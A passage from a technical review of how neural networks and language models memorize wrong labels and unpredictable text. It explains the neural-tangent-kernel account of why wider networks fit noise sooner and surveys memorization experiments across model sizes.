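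u(a) = λ·cos(2πωa/113 + φ₁)

v(b) = λ·cos(2πωb/113 + φ₂)

w(c) = λ·cos(2πωc/113 + φ₃), with φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃

Here ω is the wave's frequency, λ is its height, and each φ shifts a wave sideways. The unit squares u(a) + v(b), and the result contains a wave that depends on a + b. Multiplying that wave by w(c) produces a term that is largest when c is the correct answer. Other units cancel the unwanted terms, and units with other frequencies make the correct answer stand out more.

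Liu and Lu used networks with ReLU units, for which no exact solution is known, but the weights contained similar waves. They kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's answer weights and the same frequency in its other two lists of weights. The filtered networks got nearly every new sum right, even after training with 80% wrong answers. The discarded part could reproduce many of the wrong answers but was of little use on new sums.

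A similar filter worked less completely on a transformer. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer cut the network's fit to noisy labels from 100% to 36.8% and raised its accuracy on new sums from 76.8% to 87.8%. *Reason to Rote* describes a related result in a transformer with half a billion parameters, trained from scratch on addition with 5% wrong answers. The transformer's early layers computed the correct answer, and its later layers replaced it with the memorized one.

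The filter depends on knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves. Liu and Lu also tried keeping only the units that could contribute most to the output, which requires no such knowledge. This improved accuracy on new sums much less, so the rule and the stored errors probably share many of the same units. A network can memorize every wrong label and still contain a correct rule, but there may be no general way to extract it.

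### Human errors are easier to fit

People's labeling mistakes are less random than those in these experiments. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training pictures, with three workers per picture, and called the result CIFAR-10N. One version of the labels used the majority answer, and 9% were wrong. Another used a single worker's answers, and about 18% were wrong. A third used a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong.

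For comparison, Wei and colleagues created synthetic errors with the same rates of confusion between classes. If workers labeled a certain share of trucks as automobiles, the researchers mislabeled the same share, but chose the trucks at random. The workers' errors depended on the picture. When the researchers sorted each class into groups of similar pictures, the rates and types of error varied between groups far more than expected by chance.

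A 34-layer image classifier memorized human labeling errors more readily than synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as memorized when the network gave any class a probability above 0.95, which measures the network's confidence more than how well it fit the noisy labels. They attribute the difference to ambiguous pictures, which mislead both people and networks.

If so, the network may have learned some of the human errors as patterns, without storing each one. Its test accuracy is consistent with this. With ordinary training, the network scored 4 to 6 percentage points lower after learning from human errors than from synthetic ones at the two lower noise levels, and 9 points lower at the highest. Repeating some of the workers' mistakes on new pictures would lower its score in this way, though Wei and colleagues did not measure this directly. On CIFAR-100, the gap was only 1.2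 points.

Baygorrea and Gomes give a simpler case of a network learning errors as a pattern. They relabeled 40% of the pictures of each digit as the next digit, so many 3s were labeled 4. After one epoch the network matched 21% of the wrong labels, close to the chance level of 19%. It had begun to call some 3s "4" whether or not those pictures were mislabeled. Fitting such errors quickly is therefore weak evidence that a network memorizes individual labels quickly.

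Wei and colleagues trained only one size of network, so their experiment can't show whether wider networks fit human errors faster, as they do random ones. If the human errors follow a simple pattern, extra width may speed up fitting less, as it did for clean data in Arpit and colleagues' timings.

### Accurate networks resist new wrong labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran, 2022) tested how already trained networks respond to a wrong label, whereas the experiments described so far trained networks on wrong labels from scratch. It used two copies of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The first had been trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels and had a test accuracy of 95%. The second had been trained with half its labels randomized and had a test accuracy of 58%. The researchers then trained each copy on a single picture of a deer labeled "cat".

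The less accurate network output "cat" after 2 steps, while the more accurate one took 99. Several other designs showed the same pattern. But when a new picture had a correct label, the more accurate networks usually learned it faster.

Another comparison makes it less likely that the second network was quick because its earlier training had involved so much memorization. A network that had trained on half-randomized labels resisted a new wrong label better than an untrained network of the same design. The resistant networks shared higher accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues also proved a related result for very wide networks with one internal layer, which, together with numerical checks, implies that networks trained on cleaner labels take longer to fit a new set of random labels.

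They measured this resistance without using true labels. At regular points in training, they copied the network, trained the copy for one step on a batch of randomly labeled pictures, and recorded how far its loss on that batch fell. The network's susceptibility is the average of these drops so far. Across many designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, the correlation between susceptibility and how well the network fit the noisy labels in its actual training set was 0.88. For two designs built at several widths and trained on CIFAR-100, it was 0.75.

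These results complicate the claim that larger networks memorize wrong labels faster. One copy of GoogLeNet needed about fifty times as many steps as the other, though both were the same size, so the difference came from what each had already learned. Larger networks are also often more accurate, so size may have two opposing effects. Extra width may speed up the memorization of arbitrary labels, while better knowledge of the task may make wrong labels harder to fit.

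The timing experiments support the claim that larger networks memorize wrong labels faster when the networks start from random parameters and learn the same noisy data. But a large pretrained model trained on a few new errors could adopt them more slowly than a smaller, less accurate model. Forouzesh and colleagues' step counts do not show whether it would, because they compare networks of the same design.

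## Why gradient descent fits wrong labels late, and sooner in wider networks

When networks train on small random batches, they usually learn the patterns in a dataset before they fit random label errors, and wider networks fit both in fewer epochs. A simplified model of gradient descent explains much of this. It assumes that a network's outputs change in proportion to small changes in its parameters, so the equations for training can be solved exactly.

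### How an update on one example moves the others

Suppose a network outputs one number for each input, and the labels are +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog". Training minimizes the squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and labels. Call the difference on example i its residual, rᵢ. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the output on example i, with one entry per parameter. With n examples, one step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

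−η·(r₁g₁ + r₂g₂ + … + rₙgₙ)

To find the effect on example i's output, multiply each entry of gᵢ by the change in the matching parameter and add the results. If Kᵢⱼ stands for the same kind of product between gᵢ and gⱼ, the output on example i changes by

−η·(Kᵢ₁r₁ + Kᵢ₂r₂ + … + Kᵢₙrₙ)

The numbers Kᵢⱼ form a table with n rows and n columns, the neural tangent kernel. Each entry records how strongly an update on example j moves the output on example i. It is large for two similar tabbies and close to zero for two pictures that have little in common. If K stays the same throughout training, the full list of residuals after t steps is

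r(t) = (I − ηK)ᵗ r(0)

Here r(0) is the list of residuals before training, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged.

Multiplying certain patterns of residuals by K changes only their size. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K, and K scales each one by its eigenvalue, λ. Any list of residuals is a sum of such patterns. Each training step multiplies the part along a given eigenvector by 1 − ηλ, so the eigenvalue sets how fast that part shrinks. If ηλ = 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its starting size in about 22 steps. If ηλ = 0.001, that takes about 2,300 steps, and doubling ηλ to 0.002 halves the time to about 1,150.

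### Why isolated errors come last

Wrong labels that follow no pattern lie mostly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. For example, suppose 100 cat photos all resemble one another equally, with Kᵢⱼ = 0.5 for every pair and Kᵢᵢ = 1. If all 100 residuals are equal, each photo's update helps with every other photo, and the eigenvalue is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. If the residuals add up to zero, the updates mostly cancel, and the eigenvalue is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.002, ηλ is about 0.1 when the residuals are equal and 0.001 when they add up to zero.

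Suppose someone labels 10 of the photos "dog" at random. The average label is now 0.8, so the labels consist of 0.8 for every photo plus a correction of +0.2 for the 90 correct ones and −1.8 for the 10 wrong ones. The corrections add up to zero, so the network learns them slowly. If all outputs start at zero, they are about 0.7 after 22 steps, so the network classifies every photo as a cat, including the mislabeled ones. Its outputs on the mislabeled photos turn negative only after about 590 steps. If the small eigenvalue were twice as large, this would happen after about 290.

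The network fits all ten wrong labels at the same time here because they share one eigenvalue. Real datasets have a wide range of eigenvalues, so networks fit some wrong labels much later than others.

The network fits systematic errors sooner than isolated ones, because learning one wrong label also moves its outputs on similar examples toward the same wrong label. Suppose the 10 mislabeled cats are the dark ones, and that dark cats resemble one another more closely, with Kᵢⱼ = 0.9 between them. The pattern that separates dark cats from the others then has an eigenvalue of about 3.7, more than seven times the 0.5 of an isolated error, so the network fits these wrong labels much sooner.

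### When some errors never shrink

Some eigenvalues can be exactly zero. Suppose a network with one parameter is trained on two examples, labeled +1 and −1, and raising the parameter raises both outputs equally. If both outputs start at zero, the gradients from the two examples cancel, so the parameter never changes.

The same thing happens whenever there are fewer parameters than examples. Each gᵢ is a list of p numbers, one per parameter, and at most p such lists can be independent. If n is greater than p, at least n − p independent patterns of residuals make the sum r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ equal zero. These patterns produce no update. Their eigenvalue is zero, so each step multiplies them by 1 and they remain however long training lasts.

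For example, the cropped CIFAR-10 pictures contain 2,352 numbers each. A network with one internal layer of 21 units has 49,392 weights in that layer. If training changes only those weights and the network has a single output, K has at least 608 zero eigenvalues for 50,000 pictures. One more unit would provide enough weights to remove them.

The eigenvalues affect both how completely and how quickly a network fits wrong labels. Gradient descent never fits a label that depends on a zero eigenvalue, and it fits one that depends on a tiny eigenvalue very late. Adding parameters can make a zero eigenvalue positive, so that gradient descent eventually fits the label, and can then make the eigenvalue larger, so that it fits the label sooner.

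The argument is limited because K can change during training, which can let the network fit a pattern it previously could not. The squared loss is also stricter than classification requires, since it reaches zero only when every output equals its label of +1 or −1, while classification only requires each output to have the correct sign.

### Early learning in a linear classifier

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proved that even a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, learns the true pattern first and memorizes the wrong labels later. The data form two clusters, scattered randomly around opposite points +v and −v. Each input has p numbers, and the classifier has one weight for each. Each label has probability Δ of being replaced with one of the two classes chosen at random, so about Δ/2 of the labels are wrong.

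The theorem applies to large datasets in which the scatter is small enough and p is between (1 − Δ/2)·n and n. For example, with 1,000 examples and 20% of the labels wrong, the model must have between 800 and 1,000 weights. With high probability, training has an early stage in which each step moves the weights toward v, the direction that separates the true classes. The classifier initially gives about half of the mislabeled examples their true class, and by the end of this stage it does so for more than 99.99% of them. If training continues indefinitely, it eventually outputs every wrong label. It can do this with slightly fewer weights than examples because it uses the cross-entropy loss, which is lower for outputs on the label's side but doesn't require exact values.

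The proof also explains why the order later reverses. Each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the gap between 1 and the probability the classifier gives its label. Suppose 90 labels are correct and 10 are wrong. At the start, every probability is near 0.5, so the correct labels contribute a total push of about 45 and the wrong ones about 5, and the step points mostly toward v.

Once the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.95, the gap is 0.05 for each correct label and 0.95 for each wrong one. The totals are now 4.5 for the correct labels and 9.5 for the wrong ones, so the wrong labels dominate. From then on, the weights move mainly in directions unrelated to v that distinguish individual examples. With enough such directions, the classifier can fit every label.

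Liu and colleagues found the same order in a 34-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled pictures, then later memorized their wrong labels. The researchers then added a loss term that favors agreement with the network's own earlier predictions. This term canceled much of the gradient from the wrong labels, and the network no longer memorized them. The result supports the explanation because changing only the gradients was enough to prevent memorization.

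The theorem explains why gradient descent fits wrong labels late, but it is about a linear classifier, which has no width to vary, so it doesn't explain why wider networks fit them sooner.

### True labels and random labels

The main early result for networks with a hidden layer is that overparameterization can guarantee a complete fit. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) showed that in a wide enough network, all eigenvalues of K stay above zero throughout training, so the training loss shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step, whatever the labels are.

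*Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) restates the theorem with its conditions. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue that K would have in an infinitely wide network. It is positive if no two inputs point in the same or exactly opposite directions. Each step then multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, if the network is wide enough. The required width grows at least as fast as n⁶, which for 50,000 examples is about 10²⁸ units, ignoring constants. The one-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained had 512 units.

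This guarantee is the same for true and random labels, so it can't explain why random ones take longer to fit. Arora and colleagues therefore tracked the residuals along each eigenvector of K. They proved that in a very wide network with small starting weights, the residuals closely follow the equation above, with K fixed at its infinite-width value. The time needed to fit a set of labels then depends on how much of it lies along each eigenvector.

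They computed these eigenvectors for images from two classes of MNIST and two classes of CIFAR. In both cases, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Gradient descent fitted the true labels faster than the random ones, as the equation predicts. They also built a set of labels from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and gradient descent fitted these even more slowly than the random labels.

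The comparison used entirely random labels, but the equation also applies to datasets where only some labels are wrong. Noisy labels equal the true labels plus an error term, which is zero wherever the label is correct. Because the equation is linear, the network fits these two parts independently. It fits most of the true-label part early, but takes longer to fit the error term because random errors are spread over many eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

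### What extra width adds

In the network that Arora and colleagues studied, each entry of K is the dot product of two inputs, which measures their similarity, multiplied by the share of internal units that are active for both. In an infinitely wide network with inputs scaled to length one, the entry is 0.5 for two identical pictures, about 0.17 for two pictures at an angle of 60 degrees, and 0 for two at right angles.

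A network with few units estimates that share from a small random sample, so its K is a noisy version of the wide-network K, and the noise lowers the smallest eigenvalues. Widening the network averages K over more units, and the smallest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is never lower than the average of their smallest eigenvalues. On average, extra width therefore raises the smallest eigenvalue at the start of training, so the network fits the labels that take longest more quickly.

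The gain from extra width disappears as K approaches its limit. *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method* (2019) bounds the gap between each entry of K and its limit by a quantity inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so halving the bound takes four times as many units. *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives a similar bound for networks with many layers.

An idealized case shows how the speed-up fades. If the lists g₁ to gₙ were independent and purely random, the smallest eigenvalue for large datasets would be (1 − √(n/p))² times its limit, by a standard result in random-matrix theory. The last column of this table assumes ηλ = 0.002 in the limit.

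| Parameters per example (p/n) | Smallest eigenvalue, as a share of its limit | Steps to cut the slowest residual to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close to 0 | Extremely many |
| 2 | 0.09 | 13,400 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 4,600 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 2,050 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 1,500 |
| No limit | 1 | 1,150 |

Going from 2 to 4 parameters per example saves almost 9,000 steps, while going from 16 to 64 saves about 550. These numbers are only illustrative because real gradients are far from independent, but the diminishing returns match the timings by Arpit and colleagues, in which adding units helped only up to a point. The account also explains why that point came at a greater width with noisy data. Patterns depend on large eigenvalues, which are about right even in a fairly narrow network, while noise depends on the small ones, which need more width.

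The convergence theorems help little with this question, because they apply only to networks so wide that K has almost reached its limit. In that range, the predicted speed no longer depends on width. The speed-up occurs in the narrower networks that people actually train, where the theory is least exact.

### How the learning rate can create or hide the effect

The formula for a network's output can also make width look more important than it is. Arora and colleagues divide the sum over m internal units by √m, which keeps the eigenvalues of K from growing with width. E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, add up the units without dividing. For wide enough networks and any labels, they prove that

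loss at time t ≤ e^(−m(λₐ + β²λ_b)t) × loss at the start

Here λₐ and λ_b are the smallest eigenvalues of two kernels, one for the output weights and one for the internal layer's weights, and β is the initial size of the output weights. If β stays fixed, doubling the width m doubles the guaranteed rate, so wider networks appear to learn everything faster.

The proof treats training as continuous, but actual training takes discrete steps, which can be too large. If ηλ exceeds 2 for any eigenvalue, the factor 1 − ηλ falls below −1, and the corresponding part of the residual grows with every step. In the example with 100 cat photos, the learning rate must stay below about 0.04. If a wider network doubles every eigenvalue, the limit drops to about 0.02. With the same small learning rate at both widths, the wider network would train in half the time. Tuning the rate separately for each width would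 remove this speed-up.

A speed-up remains after the learning rate is tuned only if the small eigenvalues rise relative to the largest one. Comparisons across widths therefore need to specify how the learning rate was set. Attri and Guth adjusted it to each width. Liu and Lu used a default rate of 0.001 for every width, mostly with AdamW. Optimizers like AdamW move each parameter by an amount that depends little on the size of its gradient, so a wider network, which has more parameters moving at once, can change its output more in each step. Some of the speed-up Liu and Lu measured may come from these larger changes.

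### When the kernel changes during training

The residual equation also assumes that K stays fixed. This is nearly true in the very wide networks that the convergence theorems cover, because each unit has to move only a little for the network to fit the labels. Researchers call this lazy training. Arora and colleagues bound each unit's movement by a quantity proportional to 1/√m. Networks of ordinary size usually change their units substantially and learn new features, such as detectors for particular shapes. This changes K, and with it the patterns that the network learns quickly.

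For modular addition, K in a very wide network before training depends only on whether two sums share their first number or their second number, so the patterns with large eigenvalues depend on only one of the two numbers. Correct sums contain no such pattern, because each of the 113 answers occurs exactly once for any given first number. At the start of training, the correct answers are therefore about as hard to fit as random ones. They become easier only after the units have developed the wave-shaped weights that represent addition, and a fixed K can't describe that change.

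This accounts for the lack of a head start for correct answers in Liu and Lu's experiments, but not for the small lead that wrong answers had. Liu and Lu offer an explanation based on gradients. Let C be the sum of the loss gradients over the N_c correct labels, and W the sum over the N_w wrong ones. When each step uses the whole training set, a small step lowers the loss per example at rates proportional to

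correct labels: (C·C + C·W) / N_c

wrong labels: (W·W + C·W) / N_w

They found that C·W was negative at the start of training, so the two groups partly opposed each other, though both rates were positive. They argue that each wrong label gets a stronger push because there are fewer wrong labels.

Small group size can't be the whole reason. Suppose there are 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones, and C·W = −9. The conflict then lowers the rate for correct labels by 0.1 and the rate for wrong labels by 0.9, so being in the minority slows the wrong labels more. Their rate can be higher only if W·W / N_w is larger than C·C / N_c, so the gradients of wrong labels must reinforce one another more than those of correct labels do.

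Chance repetition among the wrong answers could have this effect. With 30% of the labels wrong, about 17 wrong answers in Liu and Lu's training set share any given first number, and usually at least two of the 17 are the same. A network can begin to fit these repeats from the first number alone, before it has learned anything about addition. Correct answers never repeat for the same first number. This explanation would also fit the finding that the lead was larger when fewer labels were wrong, because the remaining correct answers are then spread more evenly. Researchers could test it by choosing wrong answers that never repeat for the same first or second number.

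### A theory in which overfitting starts later

Montanari and Urbani (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about width in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. They conclude that overfitting starts later in larger networks.

The network has one internal layer of m units, and its output is the average of the units' contributions, each multiplied by an output weight. Training changes both the internal layer's weights and the output weights. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and its label is a function of one hidden direction in the input, plus random noise. This noise changes every label slightly instead of making a few class labels wrong, but fitting it still requires storing something about each example.

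The number of examples grows with the network, so that n/(m·d) stays constant. In the main illustrations it is 0.3, which makes the network overparameterized. When the output weights start at a fixed size that does not depend on m, training goes through three stages:

| Training time | What the network does |
|---|---|
| Around 1 | Learns the hidden direction, with nearly equal errors on training and new data |
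| Between 1 and m | Slowly lowers its training error, while its error on new data stays roughly constant |
| Around m and later | Fits the noise, while its error on new data rises |

Doubling the width therefore roughly doubles the time before overfitting but leaves the time needed to learn the pattern about the same. In the last stage, the network also loses much of what it learned about the hidden direction, an effect called feature unlearning. Stopping at the end of the first stage gives the best predictions.

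The delay occurs because the output weights start much smaller than they need to be to fit noise. To fit noise in n examples, their average size has to be at least proportional to √(n/d), which here means √m. In the simpler case of pure noise, they grow in proportion to t/√m, so they reach the required size when t is around m. If the output weights start large enough, the network fits the noise without this delay, but it largely skips the stage in which it would have learned the hidden direction.

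Most of this analysis uses methods from statistical physics and an approximation that replaces the network's errors with simpler random functions. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani also proved part of the result without the approximation, showing that the gap between training error and error on new data stays small at least until a time that grows with the fourth root of the network's width, m. This guaranteed delay grows much more slowly than the predicted one. Making the network 16 times wider doubles it, whereas the analysis predicts that overfitting starts 16 times later.

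The timing experiments kept the dataset fixed while the networks grew, whereas in the theory a network twice as wide also has twice as many noisy labels to fit, so the two sets of results are compatible. The required size of the output weights depends on n/d, and width matters only because n grows with it. With a fixed dataset, a wider network would not need larger output weights, and this reason for a delay would disappear.

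Montanari and Urbani also analyze a case where n/d is fixed, the labels are pure noise, and the output weights stay at 1. The time needed to fit the noise still grows in proportion to the width m, but this is because of the learning rate they chose. Averaging over more units weakens each unit's effect on the output, so every weight receives a smaller gradient. They multiply the learning rate by n/d, which offsets the smaller gradients when the data grow with the network but not when n/d is fixed. Multiplying it by m instead would make the fitting time level off in wider networks, as the residual equation predicts.

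The same analysis gives another link between speed and completeness. Networks with these fixed output weights can fit pure noise only up to a certain value of n/d, about 1.18 for very wide networks. As n/d approaches that limit, the fitting time rises steeply, roughly quadrupling each time the remaining distance halves.

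## How many exposures language models of different sizes need to memorize text

When a language model trains on text, the label at each position is the next token, so a 500-token passage supplies about 500 labels. Several groups have compared how quickly models of different sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, learn these labels. Nearly all of the text is ordinary and correct, so the results are only indirect evidence about incorrect labels.

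### Sample efficiency on new text

A model is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer training examples to reach a given performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured sample efficiency for transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. They trained the models on web pages and recorded the loss on held-out text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of 3.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 25.

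For models with plenty of fresh training text, they fitted this formula:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

N is the number of parameters, and S is the number of gradient steps, adjusted to the number training would need with very large batches. The first term is the loss that a model of size N would approach after unlimited training. The second is the loss that further training can still remove, and it doesn't depend on the model's size.

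A model with 100 million parameters has a first term of 2.80, and one with a billion parameters has 2.35. To reach a loss of 3.2, training must bring the second term down to 0.397 for the smaller model but only to 0.853 for the larger one:

100 million parameters: S = 2,100 / 0.397^(1/0.76) ≈ 7,080

1 billion parameters: S = 2,100 / 0.853^(1/0.76) ≈ 2,590

The gap grows quickly as the target gets harder:

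| Target loss | Steps with 100 million parameters | Steps with 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 7,080 | 2,590 |
| 3.0 | 17,800 | 3,680 |
| 2.85 | 117,000 | 5,190 |
| 2.7 | Never | 8,280 |

In this formula, a larger model reaches a given loss in fewer steps only because it approaches a lower final loss, although learning faster and learning more completely are separate in general. The larger model does ten times as much arithmetic per token, so it needs about 3.7 times as much computation to reach a loss of 3.2, even though it takes fewer steps.

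These figures describe learning from new text. At Kaplan and colleagues' usual batch size of about 524,000 tokens, the two models would need roughly 9.3 billion and 3.4 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.2. The training set had about 22 billion tokens, so neither model would finish its first pass.

The step counts above are rough because later work revised some of these findings. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that someone with ten times the computing budget should make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded in their Chinchilla study that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Others later traced much of the disagreement to training settings, such as the length of the learning-rate warmup and batch sizes that did not change with model size.

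The newer formulas also include a loss that no model can remove. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, write the loss as

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. L₀ is there because nobody can predict text perfectly. A larger N still means that a model needs a smaller D to reach the same loss, so the finding about sample efficiency survives. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, likewise treats it as a separate observation from the advice on budgets.

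Loss on new text can't measure memorization, because a model can get below L₀ only on its training text, where it can memorize tokens that can't be predicted from the context. Random label errors are unpredictable in the same way. Measuring how fast models memorize such unpredictable details requires testing them on their training text.

### Exposures to 90% memorization

Tirumala and colleagues made that measurement on transformers with 125 million, 355 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first given the text before it. Here, M(f) is the share of positions in the training set where this happens, and T(N, τ) is again the number of exposures a model of size N needs to reach a share of τ.

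Their main experiments used WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens from Wikipedia, which the models read many times. Larger models needed steadily fewer exposures to reach 90% memorization. At a threshold of 40%, size made almost no difference, because every model got there within the first few epochs. Size mattered more as the threshold rose to 95%, beyond which the small models took impractically long. In the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, the gap between small and large models also widens as the target gets harder.

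The training settings differed between sizes, but mostly in ways that should have slowed the larger models:

| Setting | 125 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per batch | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Approximate gradient steps per epoch of WikiText-103 | 200 | 50 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

The largest model took about a quarter as many steps per epoch as the smallest, at a lower learning rate, and still needed fewer epochs. Tirumala and colleagues also trained several of the sizes at a range of learning rates. At any fixed rate, the larger models reached 90% memorization in fewer exposures, so differences in learning rate can't fully explain why they memorized faster.

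Their second dataset had 39 billion tokens, too many to repeat, so they counted the gradient steps a model took before it correctly predicted a given share of the tokens in its current batch. Larger models again needed fewer steps, but this is much weaker evidence that they memorize faster. The largest models processed four times as much text per step as the smallest. Also, if the researchers recorded accuracy before each update, as is usual, the model had not yet trained on the batch, and the step counts measure sample efficiency rather than memorization.

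Results were more mixed for masked language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. On WikiText-103, smaller models needed fewer epochs to reach memorization thresholds up to 60%, but larger models needed fewer to reach thresholds of 70% and above. The smaller models' early lead might be due to batch size and learning rate, since they took more and larger steps per epoch. The learning-rate control did not include masked models, so it doesn't test this explanation. On the larger dataset, where the comparison counted steps instead of epochs, the early lead disappeared, as expected if this explanation is right.

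Tirumala and colleagues do not claim to know why larger models memorize faster, but they found that overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Larger models had generally memorized more of the training set before they began to overfit. They dated the start of overfitting to the first epoch in which the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose on held-out text.

In another experiment, a 125-million-parameter model memorized text faster when each training example began with a unique ID number. Part of the speedup came from adding the ID numbers to the model's vocabulary without using them, and putting them in front of the examples increased it further. The residual equation for gradient descent predicts a similar effect, because making examples less alike raises the small eigenvalues, so training fits their individual details sooner. But the experiment used only one model size,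 so it doesn't show whether larger models memorize faster for the same reason.

### Tokens a model could predict anyway

M(f) is next-token accuracy on the training text, so it includes tokens that a model could predict without having read the passage. For example, most language models will predict "America" after "the United States of". Such tokens are common. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that early in training, a model with a billion parameters already predicted roughly 40% of the tokens in passages it never memorized.

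Larger models predict more of these tokens, which gives them a head start. Suppose a model can predict a share g of the tokens in an unfamiliar passage and has stored a share s of the others. Then

M = g + (1 − g)·s

Let g be 0.35 for a small model and 0.45 for a large one. These values are invented, but they show where the head start matters:

| Threshold for M | Share of the other tokens the small model must store | Share the large model must store |
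|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8% | None |
| 0.9 | 85% | 82% |

The large model reaches a threshold of 0.4 without storing any text. At a threshold of 0.9, both models have to store most of the text they can't predict, so the large model's initial advantage helps it much less. The drop in exposures needed to reach 90% is therefore fairly good evidence that larger models store text faster, though measuring g for each size would strengthen it. The finding about memorization before overfitting is less certain, because larger models also predict new text better at that point, which raises M(f) without any storage.

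### Text inserted a known number of times

Researchers can remove the head start by choosing at random which texts a model sees. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into a large collection of web pages. Each text was assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and web pages that already contained it were removed. The texts assigned to appear 0 times show how well each model does on text it hasn't seen.

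The study compared models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. When both models had seen the same number of copies of a text, the larger one showed more memorization on every task, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. Some of the biographies inserted into the training data were made from templates and included long random ID codes that no model could guess. In a separate run on 100 billion tokens, 16 copies were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to fill in missing details from these biographies almost perfectly when the prompt contained the rest of the text.

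Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, made up eight entities and a set of properties, so that a "bisder", for example, "chubbles bragely". Because these facts were invented, the models couldn't guess from earlier training which property belonged to which entity. Sentences about the entities were mixed into the continued training of public Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. All the models saw the facts equally often, and the larger ones memorized them in fewer training steps.

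The larger models were also less likely to extend a new property from one entity to others in the same category. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a model that can store each fact quickly has less need to learn the categories behind them. Their measurements fit this idea, but the team did not test whether slowing memorization in a large model would make it learn the categories better.

Other recent studies also found that larger models memorize more, but they did not count exposures. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that Llama models with 3 billion parameters reproduced more of their training text than 1-billion-parameter versions trained the same way. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that the share of pretraining text a model memorizes grows with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase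 in size adds about the same number of percentage points. It also notes that Tirumala and colleagues described training curves but did not fit a law to them, so their work gives no formula for how many exposures a model of a given size will need.

### From unpredictable text to wrong answers

A model has to store invented facts, random ID codes and random label errors because nothing else in the training data predicts them. Evidence that larger language models store such facts and codes in fewer exposures therefore supports the claim that larger networks memorize arbitrary labels faster. This evidence doesn't apply to systematic label errors, which a model can learn as a rule.

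However, a wrong label also contradicts what a model would otherwise predict. Before training, a model has no strong prediction about what a bisder does. But if a training document gives Lyon as the capital of France, a capable model already assigns a high probability to "Paris", so training has to lower that probability as well as store a new association. Larger language models have usually learned more facts, so they may resist false statements more strongly, as the accurate image classifiers tested by Forouzesh and colleagues resisted wrong labels.

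The pretraining experiments can't separate this resistance from faster storage, because none of them inserted statements that contradict what the models had already learned. Researchers could separate the two by adding false statements and invented facts of the same length to the training data, at the copy counts used for the Hubble models. If larger models needed fewer copies of the invented facts but more copies of the false statements, resistance would outweigh faster storage.

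### Forgetting between exposures

In pretraining, a model may process billions of tokens between two copies of the same passage, and training on those tokens can undo what it learned from the first copy. The number of exposures a model needs to memorize the passage therefore depends on both how much it learns from each one and how much it retains between them.

A simple calculation shows how much retention can matter. Let m be the strength of a memory, from 0 to 1. Suppose that each exposure closes 30% of the remaining gap to 1, and that a share r of the memory survives until the next exposure. After each exposure,

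new m = r·m + 0.3·(1 − r·m)

| Share retained (r) | After 1 exposure | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Both models learn equally well from a first exposure, but the one that forgets less passes 0.45 in half as many exposures and ends with a much stronger memory. Slower forgetting alone could therefore make larger models memorize faster and more completely.

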